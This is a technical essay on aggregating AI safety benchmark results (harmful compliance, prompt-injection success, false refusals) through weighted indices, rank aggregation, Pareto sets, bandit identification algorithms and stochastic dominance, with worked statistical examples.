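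Artificial Analysis lists a weight for every component of its capability index, so readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate the index using their own. Version 5, which the firm announced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, and divides each share further. For example, accuracy on one test of factual knowledge counts for 10% of the index, and not guessing on the same test counts for 5%.

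The drawback of publishing the weights is that developers can see where extra effort would raise their combined score most. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training a model on a benchmark's data as manipulation of the combined ranking, and rates how difficult each dataset is to manipulate. Under a weighted average, the easiest way to climb the ranking is to train on the dataset with the most weight relative to its difficulty. Private test sets make this harder, and 60% of the capability index now comes from private tests or tests with withheld answers.

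### The noise in a weighted average

The variance of an index depends on the weights, the standard error of each metric and the covariance between metrics:

Var(index) = Σ w_j² SE_j² + 2 Σ w_j w_k Cov(x_j, x_k)

The second sum covers each pair of metrics once. The covariance is positive if chance errors in two metrics tend to go in the same direction and negative if they tend to go in opposite directions. It is zero if the evaluator drew the two sets of test cases independently, even if models that do well on one metric usually do badly on the other, because that pattern describes differences between models and not the errors in testing one model.

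If the example's three sets of cases are independent, the standard error of the gap between A and B with equal weights is

SE(A − B) = ⅓ √(0.70² + 1.19² + 1.43² + 0.85² + 0.98² + 1.09²) ≈ 0.87 points

B leads by 1.67 points, which is 1.9 standard errors, and the 95% interval runs from 3.37 points in B's favour to 0.04 points in A's. This calculation assumes that the two models' results are uncorrelated. If both models had faced the same cases and their results had a correlation of 0.3 on every metric, the standard error would be 0.73 points and B's lead would be 2.3 standard errors.

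Metrics covary when they share test cases. FORTRESS, the dataset behind one of the five evaluations in the Safety Index, has 1,010 adversarial prompts, and Scale Labs pairs each with a benign version. A model that is wary of a topic may refuse both versions, so a sample heavy in such topics lowers harmful compliance and raises false refusals. The errors then partly cancel in the index, but they can cancel only slightly when failures are rare. If the example's harmful and harmless requests were 400 such pairs, and neither model failed on both halves of any pair, the standard error would fall only from 0.87 to 0.86.

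Positive covariance can be a larger problem. For example, an agent benchmark might score each run on both prompt injection and harmful compliance, and a correlation of 0.3 between the two results would raise the standard error to 0.93.

The formula also leaves out errors by the scorer. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which grades the safety of chat systems, warns of substantial uncertainty from the evaluator model's mistakes, the sampling of prompts, and varying responses to the same prompt. If one AI judge labels the responses for every metric and is too lenient, all the components shift together, and more testing with that judge won't average out the error.

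### Changing the weights

More testing doesn't settle the weights either, because they express how bad the buyer considers each kind of failure (some methods explicitly treat them as costs). The buyer can at least find out how much the result depends on them. This table varies the weight on harmful compliance and gives the other two metrics equal weight.

| Weights (harmful compliance : prompt injection : false refusals) | A | B | C | Gap between A and B (standard error) |
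|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 5.67% | 4.00% | 6.67% | B ahead by 1.67 (0.87) |
| 2 : 1 : 1 | 4.75% | 3.75% | 5.88% | B ahead by 1.00 (0.81) |
| 6 : 1 : 1 | 3.38% | 3.38% | 4.69% | none (0.88) |
| 10 : 1 : 1 | 2.92% | 3.25% | 4.29% | A ahead by 0.33 (0.94) |

A overtakes B once harmful compliance counts for more than six times as much as each other metric. The threshold follows from the gaps of one, two and four points between the two models, because A comes out ahead only if

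w(harmful compliance) > 2 × w(prompt injection) + 4 × w(false refusals)

A buyer who doesn't mind false refusals at all would therefore prefer A at any ratio above two to one. An advertising agency and a hospital could reasonably choose different systems based on the same data.

A single error bar can't show how uncertainty about the weights interacts with uncertainty about the scores. B's lead becomes significant at the 5% level if harmful compliance counts for about 0.93 times as much as each of the other metrics, or less. A's lead never exceeds 0.9 standard errors, even if harmful compliance gets all the weight. So the results support a claim that B is safer under some weights, but they don't yet support a claim that A is safer under any.

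Equal weights are a common default. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, for instance, describes an overall grade for models that weights several sociopolitical dimensions equally. Under equal weights, a metric has more influence on the ranking when the models' scores on it differ more. The example's models span 1.5 points on harmful compliance and 4.5 on false refusals, so false refusals have three times as much influence.

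A benchmark's weight in a safety index can differ greatly from its influence on how models rank. *HELM Safety*, a suite from Stanford by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, combines five benchmarks that range from 100 prompts to 58,492 questions. Counting every case equally would give the largest benchmark, a test of social bias, 59% of the score. The suite instead reports a mean over the benchmarks, so the smallest can count as much as the largest. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited the suite's results for 81 models. On three of the four datasets that test refusal of harmful requests, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. These three datasets therefore barely affect the ranking, despite their weight in the average. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67% and accounts for most of the separation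 between models.

### Combining ranks instead of scores

Unlike an index of raw rates, an index based on ranks doesn't require a point on one metric to be comparable with a point on another. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, each against one rival on one metric. In the example, B wins five of its six comparisons, A wins four and C wins none.

Changing the list of models can change the order of those that remain on it. Suppose the buyer adds model D, with 2.5% harmful compliance, 10% prompt-injection success and 15% false refusals. D comes between A and B on the first metric and last on the other two, so A and B now each win seven of their nine contests. If the buyer also adds a similar model E, with rates of 2.7%, 11% and 16%, A wins ten of twelve and B wins nine. Adding D and E has moved A into first place, even though A and B have not changed and both new models exceed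 the buyer's limits for prompt injection and false refusals.

No other formula for combining ranks removes every such problem. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting in 1950, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With three or more models, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

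- It gives a consistent order for every possible pattern of rankings.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the combined order.
- No single task always decides the result.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

Win rates violate the last condition. Deciding each pair of models by majority vote among the metrics meets it, but the resulting order can be circular. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Beyond Arrow* from a formal logic test with three metrics (accuracy, response time and answer length). Two of the three favour GPT-4 over Qwen1.5, two favour Qwen1.5 over GPT-3.5, and two favour GPT-3.5 over GPT-4. They found such circles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects, but they searched many triples of metrics, so a circle is less likely for any one triple chosen in advance. When models were ordered by average rank,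 adding a model reversed the order of others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

The impossibility in Arrow's theorem can be avoided because real metrics don't produce every possible pattern of rankings. Majority voting among the metrics gives a consistent order if the models can be placed along a line so that each metric ranks one position highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and this condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of them. Majority voting also gives a consistent order in the three-model example. B beats A on two of the three metrics, both beat C on all three, and adding D and E doesn't change these results. However, majority voting counts every metric equally.

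A weighted average of raw failure rates isn't subject to Arrow's theorem, since it uses the size of the gaps between models, and D's results don't affect the index of A or B. But the problem can return if the designer of an index tries to even out the influence of the metrics by rescaling each one so that the best model gets 0 and the worst gets 1. Among the original three models, B then averages 0.22 and A 0.52. Adding D and E widens the scales for prompt injection and false refusals, which lowers A's average to 0.216 and leaves B's at 0.222, so the same two unsuitable models again put A first. The designer can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance.

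Zhang and Hardt also measured the instability of seven existing benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. The more the order of the models differed between tasks, the more the combined ranking shifted after changes that should not have mattered, such as adding weak models or mixing random labels into a task. None of these benchmarks was designed as a safety index, but safety metrics often rank models differently too, so we should expect indices built from them to be among the less stable.

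### How many things a safety index measures

An index would be easier to interpret if its components all measured one underlying trait. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational and aptitude tests, offers a way to check. A common version assumes that

P(model passes item) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's level of the trait, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates models above that difficulty from those below it. If one trait drives all the results, a single θ per model should predict them well.

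*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and 192 models. The UK AI Security Institute co-authored the study, which is the largest of its kind so far. It estimated a separate θ for each model on each benchmark and then, for the 134 models with complete scores, looked for a few common factors that could reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

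The first factor is refusal strictness. Three benchmarks of harmful requests lie at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, lies at the other. OR-Bench-Hard scores correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on two of the harmful-request benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. The third, labeled contextual harm, had a correlation of 0.65 with strictness.

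The evidence against a single factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. One standard criterion supported only two factors, as did one measure of fit in a separate analysis of individual items, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. The factor names are also approximate. For example, Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests, fell under the truthfulness factor.

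An unweighted average of these eight benchmarks would count some behaviour several times. Five of them test refusal of harmful requests and one tests answers to harmless ones, so a model could raise its average by refusing more of everything. Opposing components also make the order harder to determine. Suppose scores on each of two metrics vary across models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the correlation between the metrics is ρ. Their average then has a standard deviation of

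10 × √((1 + ρ)/2)

If two metrics each have a standard deviation of 10 points across models, their equally weighted average has a standard deviation of 9.7 points when their correlation is 0.89, as the study found for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. At a correlation of −0.7, it is only 3.9 points. If the two tests use separate items, sampling noise in the average is the same in both cases, so it hides more of the real differences between models when the metrics are negatively correlated.

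Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well 25 selected items could reproduce model rankings on various composite scores. For the average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the rank correlation with the full score was 0.79. It rose to 0.96 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that all three pointed in the same direction. The reversed version measures strictness well, but it is a poor guide to which model to buy because it gives models credit for refusing harmless requests.

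A good index for a decision can therefore combine separate traits. A consumer price index combines rent and bread because households pay for both, whether or not their prices rise together. Similarly, a buyer can combine harmful compliance with false refusals because both affect the buyer. But the study undermines the use of an index as a measurement of how safe a model is in general. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that evaluators report separate abilities where benchmarks diverge and justify the weights in any combined score.

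The same difficulty appears inside a single benchmark. Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench results were easier to predict with three traits (for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text) than with one. They point out that reproducing copyrighted text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training. After they removed the copyright items, separating direct from embedded requests still improved the predictions, but by much less. A metric that looks like one component of an index may already be an average weighted by the number of items of each type.

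Some publishers show the components separately, so readers can apply their own weights. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7% for chemical misuse, 6.2% for biological misuse and 8.0% for cheating on tasks. In the three-model example, the buyer needs weights only to choose between A and B. C has a higher failure rate than both on every metric, so it comes last whatever the weights.

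## Keeping every model that no other beats on all metrics

C comes last whatever the weights, so the buyer can discard it without deciding how many false refusals are worth one harmful answer. With a longer list of candidates, the buyer can likewise discard each model that another model dominates. The remaining models form the undominated set, or Pareto frontier, which in the example contains A and B.

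The main argument for the rule is that it discards only models that are worse for everyone. If B is at least as good as C on every metric, a buyer who switches from C to B loses nothing, whatever weight they put on each kind of failure. The choice between A and B depends on values, so the rule leaves it to the buyer. The undominated set is also more stable than a ranking by win rates, in which adding the unsuitable models D and E put A ahead of B. Adding them doesn't change the undominated set, because A dominates both.

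The rule also keeps models that no weighted average would choose. Suppose a model F has 2.6% harmful compliance, 5.2% prompt-injection success and 7.5% false refusals. Neither A nor B dominates it. But the midpoint between A's rates and B's is 2.5%, 5.0% and 7.0%, which is lower than F's rate on every metric. Either A or B therefore has a better index than F at any weights. A buyer who wants the fewest false refusals among models with less than 2.7% harmful compliance would still choose F.

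A dominated model is worse for every buyer only if the metrics cover everything buyers care about. If C were much cheaper than B, price would have to count as another metric, and B would no longer dominate C. The set can also contain models that hardly anyone wants. A model that refuses every request has a 100% false refusal rate, but it never complies with a harmful request or follows an injected instruction, so no model with even one failure of either kind can dominate it.

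### Weak and strict dominance

*Adaptive Algorithms for Relaxed Pareto Set Identification* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2023) distinguishes weak and strict dominance from ordinary dominance. B weakly dominates C if B's failure rate is no higher than C's on any metric, even if the two models have identical rates. B strictly dominates C if B's rate is lower on every metric.

The difference between ordinary and strict dominance matters when models tie. If C had complied with 12 harmful requests instead of 14, it would have tied with B at 3.0%. B would still dominate C, but not strictly. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, discard only strictly dominated models. They argue that someone who cares only about the tied metric has no performance reason to reject either model and might choose based on price or availability instead.

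Because failures are rare in safety tests, strict dominance may rule out few models. Two models that pass all 400 cases tie at zero failures even if their true failure rates differ, so neither can strictly dominate the other. A single benchmark that nearly every model passes without a failure could keep nearly every model on the list.

### How noise changes the set

A dominated model can look undominated if chance makes it appear better on a single metric. Suppose B's true rate is lower than C's by one standard error of the difference on every metric, and the errors are independent. B will then have the lower observed rate on every metric about 60% of the time if there are three metrics, but only 18% of the time if there are ten.

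The reverse error is dropping an undominated model because its only advantage failed to show up in testing by chance. If two models are equally safe on three metrics, one will appear to dominate the other in a quarter of tests, ignoring ties. With ten metrics, that happens in about one test in 500. Adding metrics therefore makes the buyer less likely to drop an undominated model but more likely to keep a dominated one.

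Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) observed such changes in *Mind the Gap: Measuring Generalization Performance Across Multiple Objectives*. They tried many settings of a standard machine-learning method on a credit dataset, kept the settings that were undominated on one part of the data, and scored them again on another part, where some were dominated by others. They measured the effect with the hypervolume, the volume of the score space that a set of models dominates (larger is better). When they increased the search from 200 settings to 500, the hypervolume on the selection data rose from 0.643 to 0.656. On the fresh data, a pessimistic version of the hypervolume, which assumes that the user picks badly from the chosen set, fell from 0.606 to 0.572. This looks like the winner's curse in two dimensions, since a longer search finds more settings that scored well by luck as well as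 more good ones.

### Three treatments of an uncertain claim

The simplest method compares the observed rates as if they were exact. On these point estimates, A and B both dominate C. *Efficient Computation of Probabilistic Dominance in Robust Multi-Objective Optimization* (2019) argues that comparing averages alone doesn't show how likely one option is to really dominate another.

A second treatment calculates that probability, which *Racing Multi-Objective Selection Probabilities* (2014) calls probabilistic dominance. Suppose each true gap is normally distributed around the observed gap, with the standard error as its spread. B is then better than C with probability 0.655 on harmful compliance, 0.969 on prompt injection and 0.993 on false refusals. If the errors on the three metrics are independent,

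P(B beats C on all three) = 0.655 × 0.969 × 0.993 ≈ 0.63

Whether the errors are independent makes little difference here. No matter how they are related, the joint probability is at least 0.62 and at most 0.655, which is the probability for the weakest metric.

The third treatment tests each metric separately and claims dominance only if every test passes. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Its p-value is the largest of the separate p-values, and it needs no correction for multiple tests. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses the same formula to compare one algorithm with several others. For B against C, the one-sided p-value is 0.345 for harmful compliance, and 0.031 and 0.007 for the other two metrics. Those two favour B clearly enough, but the dominance claim has a p-value of 0.345 and fails. The claim would fail even with paired data. If the models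 had faced the same requests and their results had a correlation of 0.7, the p-value for harmful compliance would still be about 0.23.

| Claim | On point estimates | Probability of dominance | p-value if every test must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| B dominates C | true | 0.63 | 0.345 |
| A dominates C | true | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| B dominates A | false | 0.16 | 0.82 |

The treatments lead to different shortlists. Point estimates leave A and B, while the tests leave all three models because they don't establish that any model dominates another. Under the probability treatment, the chance of belonging to the true undominated set is above 99% for B, about 83% for A, and about 25% for C, which A or B may dominate. Whether C stays on the shortlist then depends on the cut-off the buyer chooses.

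Requiring all tests to pass is cautious, but it reduces statistical power. *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (2026) simulated a model that had to test as better than two rivals when it was actually better than neither. Each test alone wrongly passed about 5% of the time, as designed, but both passed in only about one simulation in 2,000. As for power, if the true rates of harmful compliance were 3.0% for B and 3.5% for C, the buyer would need about 15,500 cases per model, without pairing, for an 80% chance of confirming the difference.

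However, a claim of dominance can pass every test at the 5% level even when dominance is less than 95% probable. If the p-value is 0.04 on each of three independent metrics, the claim passes, but by the calculation above the probability of dominance is only 0.88. A buyer who wants 95% confidence in dominance needs stronger evidence on each metric.

Better observed scores on every metric can be weak evidence in other fields too. *Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests* (2020) compares two optimisation algorithms over a set of benchmark problems. The most common pattern was that one algorithm did better in all four dimensions tested, but there was poor evidence that this pattern was more probable than the next most common one (p = 0.39).

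As with corrections for multiple tests, a private shortlist needs less evidence than a public claim, so the buyer can probably drop C based on the point estimates. If B doesn't truly dominate C, the most likely reason is that C complies with slightly fewer harmful requests, and the buyer would lose little by dropping a model with such a small advantage.

### Finding the set with fewer tests

A buyer who can order more tests, rather than rely on a fixed set of results, can decide which models to test next and stop testing a model once it is clear whether it is undominated. *Pareto Front Identification from Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Auer, Chiang and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a sampling problem. Each model has an unknown average on every metric, and each test returns a noisy result. The aim is to identify the undominated set at a stated confidence level with as few tests as possible.

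Their algorithm tests all models not yet accepted or rejected equally. It rejects a model once the confidence intervals show that another dominates it. It accepts a model and stops testing it once the model is undominated, or nearly so, and is no longer needed to rule out any other. Kone and colleagues proposed a more selective procedure in 2023. In each round, it finds the unconfirmed model most likely to be undominated and the rival most likely to dominate it, then tests whichever has fewer results. By 2025, Crépon, Garivier and Koolen had an algorithm that finds the exact set with optimal sample complexity, meaning that it needs about as few results as theory allows when the permitted error is very small. *Sequential Learning of the Pareto Front for Multi-objective Bandits* describes their algorithm.

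More metrics don't always mean more testing. Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier*, worked out the cost of comparing two models when the noise is normal with variance one. The number of tests grows as T × log(1/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of error and T measures the difficulty:

- If one model is better on every metric and its smallest lead is ε, then T = 8/ε².
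- If each model leads by Δ on half of M metrics, then T = 16/(MΔ²).

In the first case, a reversal on the closest metric would be enough to end the dominance, so the amount of data needed depends entirely on that metric. In the second, one model would dominate only if the other lost its lead on all M/2 metrics, and the evidence from those metrics adds up. With ten metrics and equal gaps, showing that neither model dominates takes one fifth as much data as showing that one does.

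These figures assume that each test measures every metric at once. Safety metrics usually have separate test cases, so proving dominance when the gaps are equal takes M times as many tests. In the three-model example, harmful compliance makes it hard to drop C in favour of B. It also makes it hard to keep A, which leads B only on that metric.

### VB-EGE

In October 2026, Shan and colleagues published the most recent algorithm of this kind, Vector-Borda Empirical-Gap Elimination (VB-EGE), for arena leaderboards of language models. Each comparison is on one metric, such as coding or mathematics, and the algorithm chooses which models to compare and on which metric. The theory assumes a Bradley–Terry model, as in an ordinary arena ranking, but gives each language model a separate strength on each metric.

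VB-EGE doesn't estimate those strengths. It uses Borda scores instead:

Borda score of model i on metric r = average probability that i beats each other model on r

A model with higher strength on a metric always has a higher Borda score on it, so both measures give the same undominated set. The Borda score is also easy to estimate, because a model's win rate against randomly chosen opponents is an unbiased estimate of it.

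The algorithm then computes a classification gap for each model, which measures how hard its status is to settle. For a dominated model, the gap is the largest margin by which any single rival beats it on every metric. For an undominated model i, it is the smallest value, over all rivals j, of

min(i's largest lead over j, j's largest lead over i + j's own margin of being dominated)

with a lead counted as zero if there is none, and the margin as zero if j is undominated. The first term is small if j comes close to dominating i. The second is small if i barely dominates j, in which case i has to stay in the test until j's status is clear.

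The same definitions work for failure rates. In the example, A and B each have a smallest lead of 0.5 points over C, so C's gap is 0.5 points. A and B also have gaps of 0.5 points, because either may be needed to rule out C. Once C is ruled out, only A's one-point lead over B and B's larger leads over A matter, so both their gaps rise to one point.

In each phase, VB-EGE tests every model it has not yet accepted or rejected until that model has a set total of comparisons on each metric. This total roughly quadruples from one phase to the next. When the largest estimated gap exceeds a threshold, which halves with each phase, the algorithm accepts the model with that gap if it looks undominated and rejects it otherwise. It then recomputes the gaps among the remaining models and repeats this step until no gap exceeds the threshold, and then the next phase begins.

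Shan and colleagues proved that the result is the exact undominated set with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that no classification gap is zero. *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026), which treats the related problem of finding the set on a fixed budget, makes the same assumption because exact identification is not statistically well posed without it. For K models, d metrics and gaps of at least Δ, the number of comparisons grows roughly as

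dK/Δ²

Doubling the number of models or metrics therefore roughly doubles the number of comparisons needed, and halving the gap quadruples it. In the worst case, no algorithm with the same guarantee can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. In simulations, going from 16 models to 128 raised the average number of comparisons from 363,000 to 3.5 million.

Shan and colleagues also tested VB-EGE on votes from three arenas. They sampled votes with replacement from each arena's log and ran the algorithm 100 times with δ set to 5%.

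| Arena | Models | Metrics | Undominated models | Results in the log | Average comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 35 | 5 | 3 | 73,135 | 86.8 million |
| Search | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4,305 | 124.3 million |
| Images | 12 | 8 | 3 | 23,458 | 8.8 million |

VB-EGE found the right set in every run and used the fewest comparisons of the four methods. The best alternative needed 16.5 times as many on general chat, but only 1.2 times as many on search and 1.7 on images.

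"Right" here means that the algorithm recovered the set given by the log's own win rates, treated as exact. The experiment shows that VB-EGE samples efficiently, but not that the three models it found on general chat (versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3) are truly undominated. Certifying the set with this method would take over a thousand times as many votes as the log contains. The set also depends on how the analyst treats ties, and the main experiment excluded them. Counting each tie as half a win added a fourth model, MiniMax-M1. Fitting a statistical model of ties also added MiniMax-M1 but removed GPT-4o.

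All of these metrics measure capabilities, such as coding, factual lookup and reading text in images. The method could work for failure rates, but its default settings would require far more testing. In the example, it would need about 5.8 million cases for each model and metric before it rejected C, compared with about 15,500 for a single conventional test of the closest metric. One reason is that its error bound allows for the variance of a coin toss, which is about eight times that of a 3% failure rate. Another is that its guarantee covers every decision in every phase at once. A buyer can still use the idea of focusing further tests on the models and metrics that remain unclear.

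### When almost nothing is dominated

The usual objection to the undominated set is that it stops narrowing the choice as metrics are added, because each new metric gives every model another chance to beat its rivals on something. In *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, Ilienko and Jin (2026) study how fast this happens for random points, which here represent models whose results on different metrics are independent.

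Let x_j be the share of possible models that are safer than a given model on metric j. A random rival is safer on all d metrics with probability x₁x₂…x_d, so none of the n − 1 rivals dominates the model with probability (1 − x₁x₂…x_d)^(n−1). Averaging over all possible models and multiplying by n gives the expected size of the undominated set:

| Metrics | Undominated, out of 10 models | Undominated, out of 100 models |
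|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 43.9 |

For a fixed number of metrics d and a very large number of models n, the number of models kept grows as (log n)^(d−1)/(d−1)!, with natural logarithms. Ilienko and Jin also found that once the number of metrics rises well above 2.885 × log n, usually no model is dominated. That threshold is between six and seven metrics for ten models, and only about 13 for a hundred.

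Real metrics are seldom independent. On general chat, five independent metrics would leave about 22 of the 35 models undominated, but in the log only three are. Models that are good at one task tend to be good at others, so a few of them dominate the rest. Safety metrics may leave more models undominated, because refusing more harmful requests often goes with refusing more harmless ones. If two metrics ranked the models in exactly opposite orders, no model would dominate any other. The arena results are therefore a poor guide to how many models would be undominated on safety metrics.

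### Making the set smaller

One reply to the objection is to ignore small differences. Kone and colleagues (2023) formalise this with two kinds of indifference margin. The first allows a dominated model onto the shortlist if a small improvement on every metric would make it undominated. This reduces the testing needed but can lengthen the list. The second lets the buyer drop an undominated model if a model already on the list is better or only slightly worse on every metric. In the example, a margin of just over one point would let the buyer drop A and keep only B, because A's only advantage is one point on harmful compliance.

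But A's rate is 2% and B's is 3%, so a buyer using the margin would treat a 50% increase in harmful compliance as negligible. Margins should therefore differ between metrics, and setting them takes the same kind of judgement as setting weights. Small tests also need wide margins. With 400 cases, the buyer could show only that B's rate of harmful compliance is at most about 1.6 points higher than C's, which is more than half of B's observed rate.

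Using fewer metrics also shrinks the set. Under strict dominance, removing a metric never brings a discarded model back. When Shan and colleagues kept just the general, coding and mathematics scores from the chat arena, only Gemini 2.5 Pro remained. In the example, only B remains if the buyer ignores harmful compliance. Merging several benchmarks that measure the same behaviour is easier to defend than dropping a metric, because a small lead on one of five refusal tests is a weak reason to keep a model.

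The third reply is to accept a large set and use a second rule to choose within it. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025), in *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback*, look for undominated options among those that meet set requirements, such as a minimum performance on each metric. This removes the model that refuses everything, because its false refusals exceed the buyer's limit of 12%. When the requirements are upper limits on failure rates, the buyer could in principle apply them before or after checking for dominance, because a dominating model meets every limit that the dominated one meets. With noisy results, an algorithm that checked requirements and dominance together needed significantly fewer samples than one that first found the acceptable options and then their undominated set. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) instead uses the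 undominated set as a list of candidates to test against limits.

In the example, A and B both have observed rates within all three limits, so limits on the observed rates don't settle the choice. The buyer could return to weighting the metrics, but would now be choosing between two models instead of three, and anyone who disagreed with the choice could see which model the buyer turned down.

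## Comparing whole distributions of scores instead of averages

So far the choice between A and B has depended on how often each model fails. A failure rate counts every failure equally, even though one harmful answer may repeat information found in any library and another may give working instructions for making a poison. An average harm score accounts for severity, but many mild failures can produce the same average as a few grave ones. A buyer who could tolerate the mild failures but not a grave one has to compare the full distributions of scores.

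Suppose a scorer rates the severity of every response in the harmful-compliance test from 0 (safe) to 10, and the failures in the three-model example divide like this:

| Severity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All failures | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Mean severity over 400 responses | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

A and B now have the same mean. A fails less often, but half of its failures are severe, while none of B's are.

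### First-order and second-order dominance

Ordinary dominance compares one average per metric. Stochastic dominance, which economists use to compare risky prospects, compares all the scores on a metric. Model X first-order dominates model Y if, for every severity level t,

P(X's severity > t) ≤ P(Y's severity > t)

Both A and B first-order dominate C, because C has at least as many failures above every severity level. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A has fewer failures overall but more with a severity of 8. If two models have equal means, neither can first-order dominate the other unless their distributions are identical. When one model first-order dominates another, everyone who prefers less harm should prefer the dominant one, whatever numbers the scorer assigns to the severity levels, as long as the numbers keep the levels in the same order.

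Second-order dominance compares systems by their worst responses. X second-order dominates Y if, for every fraction p, the average severity of the worst fraction p of X's responses is no higher than that of Y's. In finance, this tail average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

| Worst share of responses | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 2% | 4.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
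| 3% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 100% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

B second-order dominates A, so every cautious buyer should prefer B on this metric. A buyer is cautious if each further point of severity matters to them at least as much as the one before. B's dominance depends on the severity scores the scorer assigned. If the severe failures had counted as 7 instead of 8, A's mean would be 0.08. B would then no longer dominate, because the last row of the table is the mean, and B's would be higher than A's.

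### Almost dominance

Exact dominance has to hold at every level, so a single crossing is enough to break it, and no finite sample can confirm it everywhere. Statisticians therefore measure how badly a pair of models violates it. Let Q(q) be the severity that a share q of a model's responses do not exceed. The violation ratio for the claim that X first-order dominates Y is

ε = ∫ (Q_X − Q_Y)₊² dq / ∫ (Q_X − Q_Y)² dq

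where the plus sign means that only the stretches where X is worse count. The ratio is 0 if X dominates Y and 1 if Y dominates X. For the claim that B dominates A it is 0.34, and for the reverse claim it is 0.66. "Almost" dominance means that the ratio is below a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.4 would put B ahead of A, and a threshold of 0.25 would leave them unordered.

The second-order ratio compares running totals of severity, starting from the worst response, instead of single severities. It can be sensitive to a single rating when failures are rare. If the scorer lowered one of A's severe ratings from 8 to 7, the ratio for B over A would rise from 0 to about 0.20.

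### IBM's risk-aware benchmarking

In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) turned these ideas into a ranking procedure. They average each model's violation ratios against all its rivals and rank the models by that average, which avoids having to choose a threshold. In the example, B scores 0.17, A 0.33 and C 1. They test every pair with a Bonferroni correction and combine the results by Borda count, which awards points for each model's position. As with win rates, adding a model can reorder the others.

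The procedure handles several metrics in either of two ways. One is to rank the models on each metric separately and then merge the rankings. The other is to build a portfolio, which gives each response one score:

portfolio score = F₁^λ₁ × F₂^λ₂ × … × F_N^λ_N

F_j is the response's percentile on metric j among the pooled responses of all the models, with higher being better, and the weights λ_j add up to 1. A safety index averages each metric over responses before combining the metrics, whereas a portfolio combines the metrics for each response, so a response that is terrible on one metric keeps a low score and appears in the lower tail. The percentiles put metrics with different units on one scale, but they discard the distances between scores.

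A portfolio requires a score on every metric for every response. The example uses separate test cases for each metric, so the buyer could only use the per-metric version. The theory behind the tests also assumes large samples of scores that vary continuously within a bounded range.

The experiments compared 12 models, now outdated, on 5,000 instructions using eight automatic measures of text quality. The second-order portfolio ranking had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.75 with a ranking based on ChatGPT's judgements. Flan-T5 came close to last in the other rankings but sixth by mean win rate, which does not account for how badly a model loses.

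A second experiment measured toxicity in about 200,000 completions from each of five models. MPT 30B ranked first, and within the Llama 2 family the larger models were more toxic. In the combined results, first-order and second-order tests ranked the models the same way. Scoring each completion together with its prompt made more difference than the choice of test, moving Falcon 40B from fourth place to second.

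### Keeping the metrics together

Separate tests for each metric don't show whether different failures occur in the same responses. Suppose two models each leak private data in 2% of responses and insult the user in 2%. If the first model's leaks and insults always occur together and the second model's never do, the two models score the same on each metric, but 2% of the first model's responses are bad, compared with 4% of the second's. Each of the first model's bad responses is worse, though, because it contains both failures.

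*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that uses this information. Under its definition, model X dominates model Y if X's responses can be matched with Y's so that, in every pair, X's response is at least as good on every metric. Optimal transport finds the matching with the smallest total penalty, where a pair's penalty grows the further X's response falls short. Dividing that total by the smallest total possible when Y's shortfalls are penalized too gives a violation ratio between 0 and 1.

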